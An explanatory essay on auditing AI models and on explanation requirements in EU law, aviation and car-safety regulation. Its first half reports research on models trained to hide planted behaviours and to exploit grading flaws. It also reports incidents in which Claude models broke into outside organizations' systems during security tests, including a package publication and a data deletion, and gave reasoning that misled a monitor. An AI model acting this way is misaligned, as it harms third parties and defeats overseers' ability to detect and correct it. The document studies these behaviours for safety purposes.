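Someone must notice a behavior before they can test how an edit changes it. Researchers use auditing games to study how auditors find behaviors. The organizers train an unusual behavior into a model, and an auditor who doesn't know the behavior tries to identify it by examining the model. Since the organizers know the answer, they can measure a tool's uplift, which is how much better auditors do with the tool than without it.

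Marks and colleagues ran the first such game in 2025 with four teams of people. Three teams discovered the model's hidden objective, which was to get high scores by exploiting flaws in how its answers were graded. A team can play only once, because afterward it knows the answer, so later researchers replaced the people with AI agents, which can start each game afresh.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviors

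*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used such agents to compare auditing tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each version has one of 14 planted behaviors. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation, while others appear only in certain circumstances. For example, one version gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally.

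The researchers planted each behavior in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the model had supposedly behaved this way. Many of the models then admitted the behavior when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to. In the weaker version, the models learned from answers that hid the behavior. The stronger version also penalized answers that revealed it. Fourteen behaviors, two ways of planting them and two kinds of secrecy training make 56 models.

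The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model in all 13 setups, and in 12 of them it also had another tool. After writing about 25,000 tokens, it had to list ten guesses, and a run succeeded if another language model judged that any of them matched the planted behavior. This is a generous standard, because a real auditor with ten guesses would not know which one was right. The agent audited every model 16 times in each setup, so each figure in the table comes from 896 runs.

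| Tool added to chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied prompts, continuing plain text | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts, writing the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Many varied prompts, completing partly written answers | 51.6% |
| The same three methods, one prompt at a time | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

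The three best tools have another language model write 20 or 100 different prompts at once. The tools then run the audited model on all of these prompts and return the results to the agent. The same methods were no better than chat when the agent had to write each prompt itself.

Success also depended heavily on how the model had learned its behavior. On models trained on documents, the best tool, which has the model continue plain text, succeeded in 86.6% of runs when the secrecy training was weaker and 82.6% when it was stronger. Its overall average was 58.0%, which implies a success rate of only about 31% on models trained on demonstrations. Continuing plain text is a natural way to bring out behavior learned from documents, but an auditor usually doesn't know how a model acquired its behavior.

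Five tools, including sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, read or altered the model's internals. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker secrecy training, these tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. One of the five, honesty steering, lowered success by 11 points on these models, so the other four must have raised it by about 11 points on average. However, the researchers had tuned the tools on 12 of the 56 models, including six of the 14 easiest, so the gain may be somewhat inflated.

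On models trained on demonstrations with the weaker secrecy training, the five tools changed average success by less than one point. With the stronger secrecy training, they lowered it by 3.5 points on models trained on documents and 3.8 points on models trained on demonstrations. On the latter models, none of the 12 tools raised success by more than 2.1 points over chat alone, and nine lowered it.

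### From evidence to a correct guess

A tool can find good evidence without helping the auditor, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They found it by also testing the tools' outputs without an agent. In one of these tests, a language model that knew the planted behavior judged whether each output pointed to it. Some tools did well there but gave the agents little or no help.

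One reason is that agents often ignored a useful tool. In two-thirds of the runs where they could have the model continue plain text, they never did. Agents with the simple version succeeded in only about 15% of runs on behaviors that the version with many prompts reliably exposed. Part of the best tools' advantage may therefore come from doing work that the agent would otherwise have skipped.

Evidence can also lead auditors to explore fewer other ideas. The summaries in the table came from Petri, a program that holds test conversations with a model and picks out the most worrying ones. Agents that read the summaries asked the model about a third as many questions as agents with chat alone, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas from them. Agents with summaries named the model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17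 for chat alone, but named its strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone.

The honesty steering misled agents in a different way. It often made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the agents then investigated these confessions.

Auditing agents can have accurate evidence and still not form the right hypothesis. One model wrote programs that contained the expected test results instead of solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the connection is easy to see only for someone who already knows the behavior. The agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed it. Similarly, Petri's summaries of ordinary conversations described a model that became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but agents mistook this for flattery.

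A tool that reads a model's internals can still give an agent a useful direction. One model was skeptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. On the version that was trained on documents and given the weaker secrecy training, agents with only chat discovered this in one of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance, they discovered it in eight. However, they succeeded in 15 runs with each of two tools that generate many prompts, and in 14 with activation oracles.

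The agent's ability probably affects these results. A stronger model than Claude Haiku 4.5 might use the simple tools more often or recognize what a feature implies. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve.

### Naming a behavior and stating when it occurs

In this benchmark, sampling a model's behavior widely was more useful than inspecting its internals. But the two kinds of tool used different prompts. The three tools that read activations returned a fixed analysis of 50 general prompts, and the agent could not apply them to any others. A behavior that appears only when the user works at Anthropic might leave no trace in those activations. The sampling tools could try up to 100 new prompts at a time, and the agent could suggest a theme for them. A fairer comparison would apply the activation tools to the same varied prompts.

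An auditor can also guess a hidden behavior correctly without establishing a failure condition. The benchmark checks whether the agent has named the behavior, but not whether it can say how often the behavior occurs or what triggers it. Suppose an auditor correctly guesses that a model is too positive toward Anthropic's researchers. To establish a failure condition, the auditor would have to give the model the same piece of work many times, change only the user's stated employer, and compare how often the model leaves out criticism.

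When one tool had the model write users' messages, many of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. This led agents to compare how the model treated people from different AI companies. They named the hidden behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. None of the tools for reading or altering the model's internals helped with this behavior.

Planted behaviors may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training on a narrow topic changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, while a harmful behavior that emerges from ordinary training may be more diffuse. Karvonen and colleagues likewise doubt that gains on planted behaviors carry over to natural ones. They chose their three activation-reading tools because all three had helped in earlier auditing games, yet none helped predict the effects of edits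 on natural behaviors.

Some of the first AuditBench models also learned, by accident, to continue past the end of an answer and invent the user's reply. A language model scanned 11,060 audit transcripts and found this in 2,240, all but five of which came from models with the stronger secrecy training. The behavior was visible in individual transcripts, but the count across all the models helped the researchers find its cause. About 11% of the examples in the stronger secrecy training data ended with a user's message instead of the model's answer. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. In the worst affected model, the rate fell from 66.3% of responses to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms.

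### Four break-ins during security tests

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) deals with a harmful behavior that nobody had planted. In four incidents, Claude models broke into the systems of outside organizations while Anthropic was testing the models' hacking skills. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside machines installed. One of those machines leaked a password, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded user data and deleted an account.

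All four incidents occurred in exercises, built by the same outside company, where a model had to break into a practice system and retrieve secret data. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. In three incidents, the model had lost its practice target or spent a long time failing to get the data from it before turning to outside systems.

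These circumstances suggest that a model may fail when it has an impossible or very hard task, an open connection and unclear limits. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. But it doesn't report how many of those runs had the same circumstances but no break-in, so the failure rate under these conditions is unknown.

### What the transcripts contributed

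The transcripts include the models' written reasoning as well as their actions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) relied on this reasoning and treated the first three incidents mainly as operational failures, in which the models attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that conclusion and acknowledged that it should not have inferred the models' beliefs from their statements alone.

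Reading the transcripts was still essential because it established what each model had done and showed that the models gave different reasons. Mythos 5 wrote that the internet it had reached was simulated, while Opus 4.7 wrote that the company was real but was part of the exercise. Anthropic could test these reasons with counterfactual experiments, editing the transcripts and replaying them from the edited point with simulated responses.

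For Opus 4.7, the stated reason was a good guide:

| Edit to the transcript | Replays in which Opus 4.7 accessed the company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| Notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Evidence that the attack was unauthorized made a large difference, but evidence that the company was real made almost none, as expected of a model that had already accepted this.

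The reason Mythos 5 gave for its attack, that the internet was a simulation, was a poor guide to its behavior. If it had attacked only for that reason, evidence that the internet was real should have stopped it. Adding such evidence at the point where the model committed to publishing the package raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the internet might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays with or without the evidence. It abandoned its original plan only after an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays.

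Another test suggests that the model's earlier actions influenced how it read the evidence. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each response the model had received from outside systems, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the responses came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognized such evidence in only 1% of its actions.

A single transcript can also make a rare outcome look typical. In the third incident, an unreleased research model recognized the name of a real company and ended its attack. When Anthropic replayed the transcript from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. Someone who read only the original transcript might therefore overestimate how often this model stops when it realizes that its target is real.

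Asking a model about its plans can be misleading too. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, had a similar incident in its own tests of Mythos 5. The model took unauthorized actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst of them, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that run in a simulator. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its work, indicating that the project's owner was a real person with no connection to the test. The more of this information they added, the more often the model said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 additions. When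 the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

Tools that read a model's internals contributed less. Anthropic applied natural-language autoencoders to 234 actions in which Mythos 5 had described its surroundings as simulated. For 44 (19%), the autoencoders' texts indicated that something was real. This could mean that the model had doubts it didn't write down, but Anthropic considers the evidence weak because these tools can produce false statements.

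The written reasoning also affected automated oversight. Anthropic tested a monitor, a language model that reads transcripts afterward and flags dangerous actions. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and kept the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning isn't a general solution. In the incident with the research model, the monitor detected the harm only because the model had written about it.

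Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed how severe the problem was. They had never included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of being real. Anthropic has since added such exercises to its tests. In a simulated version, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the program that ran the exercise was trying to provoke harmful behavior. In every harmful run, the model had also written, correctly this time, that at least part of its surroundings was fake.

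## What law and certification ask to be explained

Anthropic chose how to investigate these break-ins and what to publish about them. In regulated fields, laws and certification bodies determine who must explain a system's behavior and to whom. The European Union's AI Act requires explanations of single outputs for some readers and descriptions of failure conditions for others. Rules for aircraft and cars mostly cover the conditions under which a system works or fails.

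### A right to the reasons for one decision

The European Commission's *Article 86* page gives the official text of the AI Act's right to an explanation. The right applies when a deployer, an organization that uses an AI system, bases a decision on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken."

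The right covers only the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants and scoring people's credit. It excludes one item on that list, safety components of critical infrastructure such as road traffic and water supply. It also doesn't cover systems that count as high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

Article 86 concerns the decision, and a model's output may be only part of it. Suppose a bank refuses a loan after a model gives the applicant a low score. The bank has to explain whether the score alone determined the refusal or a loan officer weighed it against other evidence. An attribution cannot show which of these happened.

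According to the Act's preamble (Springlex copy), the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. The European consumer organization BEUC likewise argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. SHAP scores are poorly suited to this because they don't show whether a higher income would have secured a rejected applicant the loan. A list of the figures the bank used would help more if one of them were wrong.

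The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already contains a similar right, mainly for decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Article 86 is therefore likely to have a limited practical effect, according to an opinion article published by AlgoSoc. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the GDPR right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case in which a mobile phone company had turned down a customer after an automated credit check. The court held that handing over a complex formula would not be enough, but that telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result could be. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which an authority can check by having the company run the altered application.

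### Whether the right already applies

Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These duties, in Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products.

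Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its date did not move. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte also notes in *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) that the general date of 2 August 2026 still stands.

But the right may not apply to any system yet, because the Omnibus postponed almost all of Article 6, which determines which systems count as high-risk. On one reading, someone whom a bank turned down in autumn 2026 can already demand an explanation, because Annex III lists credit scoring. On another, no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. The dates alone don't settle which reading is correct, so a court may have to decide.

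The Omnibus also amended Article 111, which exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterward. The exemption applies to "operators," which include deployers, so a bank that keeps using an older credit model might never owe anyone an Article 86 explanation. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

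Even if the right already applies, people may find it hard to use. Until December 2027, deployers don't have to tell people that they used a high-risk system to make a decision about them. Providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, don't yet have to give deployers the information required by Article 13. For 16 months, a bank could have to explain a model to a customer even though the model's provider doesn't yet have to give the bank instructions.

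### What a provider must tell a deployer

Article 13 requires providers to supply instructions for use with every high-risk system. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, covers both explaining single outputs and explaining when a model fails, but the requirement is stronger for one than for the other.

| What the instructions must contain | Qualifier in the text | Kind of information |
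|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy, and circumstances that may affect it | "known and foreseeable" | Failure conditions |
| Circumstances that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | "known or foreseeable" | Failure conditions |
| Performance for particular people or groups | "when appropriate" | Failure conditions |
| The system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output | "where applicable" | Single-output explanations |
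| Information that helps deployers interpret the output | "where applicable" | Single-output explanations |

A provider must always disclose the circumstances it knows about. But if its system has no means of explaining outputs, the provider has nothing to describe under the clause on explaining outputs. Article 13 still requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, but it doesn't prescribe attributions or any other method.

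A provider can also describe the required failure conditions vaguely. "Accuracy may fall in poor light" names a circumstance, but a deployer couldn't use it to predict how often the stop-sign detector will miss a sign. They could if the instructions stated that the detector misses 60% of stop signs at night in rain and 5.7% elsewhere. Article 13 requires instructions to be "concise, complete, correct and clear," which gives an authority grounds to object to the vague version. But the article doesn't require a provider to state an error rate for each circumstance or to confirm it on a holdout set.

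The word "foreseeable" matters because a provider that never looks for weak spots will know of few. If slice discovery becomes routine, a provider will find it harder to call a weak spot unforeseeable when a standard search would have found it.

### Aircraft: a stated domain and evidence for it

For aircraft, the AI Act leaves most of the detail to aviation law. European Union legislators expect aviation law to adopt requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 of the Act. These include Article 13 but not Article 86, so a passenger will have no right under the Act to an explanation of what a landing system did on a particular flight.

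The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its early thinking on machine learning in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in 2024. The paper covers systems that assist people (Level 1) or work with them as a team (Level 2). Companies can use it to prepare for certification until binding rules exist, though EASA did not intend it as definitive guidance.

One of its central ideas is the operational design domain, the conditions a system is designed for. For a system that finds the runway in camera images, these could be the distances and angles in *LARD 2.0*, along with limits on light and visibility. The company has to define the domain and show that its data cover all of it and that the system performs well enough throughout.

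If tests reveal a failure condition inside the domain, the company can improve the system or narrow the domain. How much narrowing helps depends on how reliably someone or something notices that the system has left the domain. If the stop-sign detector's domain excluded rainy nights, and the detector were always switched off on those nights, its error rate would fall from 10% to 5.7%. If a monitor recognized only half of the rainy nights, the detector would still run for 40 of the 80 rainy-night photographs. It would miss about 24 of those signs in addition to the 52 missed elsewhere, an error rate of 7.9%.

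EASA's second central idea is learning assurance. In conventional aviation software, engineers trace each piece of code back to a written requirement. Nobody can trace a neural network's weights like this, so learning assurance covers how the developer collected the data, trained the model and tested it. The concept paper lists the completeness and representativeness of the data and the absence of unintended behavior among the main challenges.

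Testing alone can't replace this evidence when the acceptable failure rate is very low. If a system fails with probability $p$ in each hour, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent hours is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below $p$, a tester needs

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

hours without a failure. For the most serious failures of large aircraft, the usual target is about one in a billion flight hours, which would require some three billion hours of testing. Certifiers therefore also rely on evidence about how engineers built the system, and on designs where other equipment catches its errors.

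### Who receives an explanation in aviation

The concept paper covers explainability in two places. "Operational explainability" comes under human factors and is for people using the system, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. They need relevant and reliable information while they still have time to act. For a pilot about to land, a warning that the runway detector is outside its domain would probably be more useful than a heat map of the last camera image.

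EASA's framework places "development and post-ops explainability" under AI assurance. It is for engineers, certification staff and investigators, who have more time and different questions. Engineers may want to understand the model as a whole or examine single outputs. Investigators need to work out afterward why a system behaved as it did, so the company must have recorded suitable data during the flight. The framework therefore includes both single-output explanations and failure conditions.

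In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first regulatory proposal on AI. EASA says it contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the part of the AI Act that includes Article 13. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal deals with Level 1 and Level 2 systems and covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics.

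The proposal provides a generic framework, which a second proposal will apply to the regulations for particular fields of aviation. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that EASA planned to publish the second proposal in 2026. It is unclear whether EASA has kept to that schedule.

In a 2026 paper, EASA argues that assurance effort should depend on the safety risk and on how heavily people rely on the system. It applies the same principle to AI-based tools that aviation organizations use. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need formal approval, known as qualification. If people rely on the output for safety without verifying it, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

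This distinction would make sense for tools that explain failures. When an AI-based slice-discovery program reports a failure condition, engineers can verify it by running the model on new examples, but if the program reports none, they have no finding to test. A company that used an empty result to support certification would be relying on the program itself, so a certifier would need to know what kinds of failure condition the program can find.

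### Triggering conditions on the road

Road-safety engineers distinguish hazards caused by a broken part from hazards that arise when everything works as designed. ISO 21448 (2022), an international standard for road vehicles, covers the second kind. For example, a working camera may be unable to show a stop sign against a low sun. The standard calls such a weakness a functional insufficiency. A triggering condition is a specific condition in a driving scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behavior.

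In the stop-sign example, the insufficiency might be that the detector can't tell a sign from bright reflections. The triggering condition would be headlight glare on a wet road, and the hazardous behavior would be that the car doesn't stop.

Triggering conditions differ from failure conditions in two ways. A triggering condition contributes to the hazardous behavior, while a failure condition only has to be associated with more errors. If the detector misses more signs on rainy nights only because more of the signs in those photographs are far away, "night and rain" is a failure condition, but the triggering condition is distance. A triggering condition also has to create a hazard. If a detector often misreads the lettering on advertisements in the rain without endangering anyone, rain is a failure condition but not a triggering condition.

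Under ISO 21448, engineers classify scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They make known hazardous scenarios safer by improving the system or restricting its use, and they search for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and driving. Slice discovery can help find unknown hazardous scenarios, and rules learned in a simulator can describe the limits of those scenarios in degrees or meters. Engineers have to decide in advance how much remaining risk is acceptable, because they can never show that they have found every hazardous scenario.

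### The American inquiry into Tesla

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the road-safety regulator investigates possible defects once the cars are in use. In its inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, the regulator grouped crashes that happened in poor visibility and asked whether the system could recognize that condition and warn the driver in time. This reasoning is similar to that of ISO 21448, although the standard plays no formal part in the inquiry.

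Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. According to NHTSA, it then developed a system to detect when the cameras' view had degraded. Tesla began developing an update to that system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. Its responses to the investigators revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one Full Self-Driving lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

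Tesla has said publicly that it solved part of the problem with a "direct photon-counting" capability, which it described in April 2025 as eliminating the degradation caused by glare. Comparing the system's performance in glare with and without the capability could test this claim. But when NHTSA reported in March 2026 on its first phase, it didn't know when Tesla had released the update to the detection system or which cars had received it.

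The count of crashes may also be incomplete. Tesla told the investigators that limits in its data and labeling kept it from consistently identifying crashes that happened while the system was on. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period it reviewed. An estimate of the crash rate in glare could therefore be too low, even with a count of safe drives.

In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis and added six recent incidents that may be related. NHTSA must take this step before it can seek a recall, according to a Reuters report cited in *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026).

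The information request that followed in July also covers what Tesla knew. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla had given the regulator an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us," and that the regulator now wants the related messages, test records and data. The regulator considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The title alone proves little, but the tests behind it could show whether Tesla knew of a triggering condition before the crashes.

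Tesla originally had until 12 August to answer and faced penalties of up to $27,874 a day if it failed to respond fully. NHTSA gave it more time for some of the questions, according to the agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). By early December 2026, there was no public report of a recall or of the inquiry closing.

### Why the demands differ

Someone who contests a decision has to show what was wrong with that decision. A loan applicant can object that the bank used an outdated income figure, considered an unlawful factor or never let a person review the case. If she learns only that the model wrongly rejects 12% of self-employed applicants, she has a reason to ask for a review but still can't tell whether it wrongly rejected her.

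Someone who permits a system to operate has to judge cases that have not happened yet. If the conditions $c$ don't overlap and together cover all the driving, the expected harm per sign is

$$R = \sum_c P(c)\,p_c\,h_c$$

where $P(c)$ is how often condition $c$ occurs, $p_c$ is the error rate under that condition, and $h_c$ is the average harm from an error. Suppose that a missed stop sign does twice as much harm on a rainy night as elsewhere, because the car takes longer to stop. Rainy nights would then account for about 65% of the expected harm, although they hold only 48% of the detector's misses. A certifier can recalculate the total for a drier city by changing $P(c)$. Any number of heat maps would leave all three quantities unknown.

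The two needs can overlap. An applicant who suspects discrimination may have to compare how the bank treats different groups, and an explanation of her own case doesn't contain that comparison. Article 13 can require the provider to report performance by group, but only to the deployer. However, under the amended Article 77, a public body that enforces equality law can obtain documentation that it needs for its work through the authority that supervises the market, and could then examine a pattern that the applicant cannot see.

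### What investigators need after an accident

Certifiers and regulators also have good reason to want single-output explanations. After a crash, an investigator has one event to explain and may have to decide quickly whether other vehicles are in danger. If a known triggering condition was present, restricting the system's use in that condition may be enough. But if the cause is new, the stated domain may be wrong, and the investigator cannot tell where from existing error rates.

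An investigator can't group crashes by a shared condition without an account of each one. Tesla's analysis of which of the nine crashes the later update might have affected is also an account of single cases, based on what would have happened with different software.

But investigators need a different kind of single-output explanation from the attributions researchers usually study. The records NHTSA requested for each crash let investigators reconstruct the sequence of events. If the manufacturer also kept the sensor data, engineers could replay the moments before the crash with the glare removed or the newer software installed. A heat map could suggest what to change in such a replay, but its result would be weaker evidence about the cause than the result of the replay.

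Aviation already records flights so that investigators can work out afterwards what happened. EASA's emphasis on explanation after operations extends this practice to machine learning, where a record of the output alone may not be enough. To find out why a runway detector gave a wrong position, investigators would need the camera images, the exact version of the model and the state of any monitor.

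### A requirement is not evidence that explanations work

A legislator can require an explanation before anyone knows how to produce a reliable one. Article 86 requires explanations to be "clear and meaningful," but it sets no procedure for checking whether an explanation accurately describes the model. Since attribution methods often give different explanations for the same output, a deployer could choose the one that makes its decision look most reasonable. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg showed that an auditor who sees only outputs and explanations may need an impractical amount of data to detect false explanations.

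Even a true explanation may not protect anyone. In the trial with 457 clinicians, heat maps did not significantly reduce the harm from a biased model. A rule requiring hospitals to display such maps would create a record of compliance but might not prevent many wrong diagnoses.

Requirements to disclose failure conditions have the same weakness. A provider could fill its instructions with dozens of untested warnings, which would protect it from blame but not help a hospital identify which cases to handle differently. A company could also define an operational design domain so narrowly that its test results look excellent, and sell the system to people who will regularly use it outside that domain.

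There is little public evidence about how certifiers use either kind of explanation. EASA's concept paper includes worked examples in which companies and the agency partly applied its guidelines, including a visual landing system from Daedalean and an automatic taxiing system from Boeing. EASA says these examples show that its objectives are achievable. NHTSA's letters show what investigators ask for in one inquiry. Neither the examples nor the letters are a controlled test of whether certifiers make better decisions with an explanation.

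Researchers could run such a test by giving certification staff the same test results for several systems, some with planted weak spots, and randomly adding attributions, failure conditions or neither. They could then measure how often the staff approved a faulty system, rejected a sound one or set limits that excluded the weak spot.
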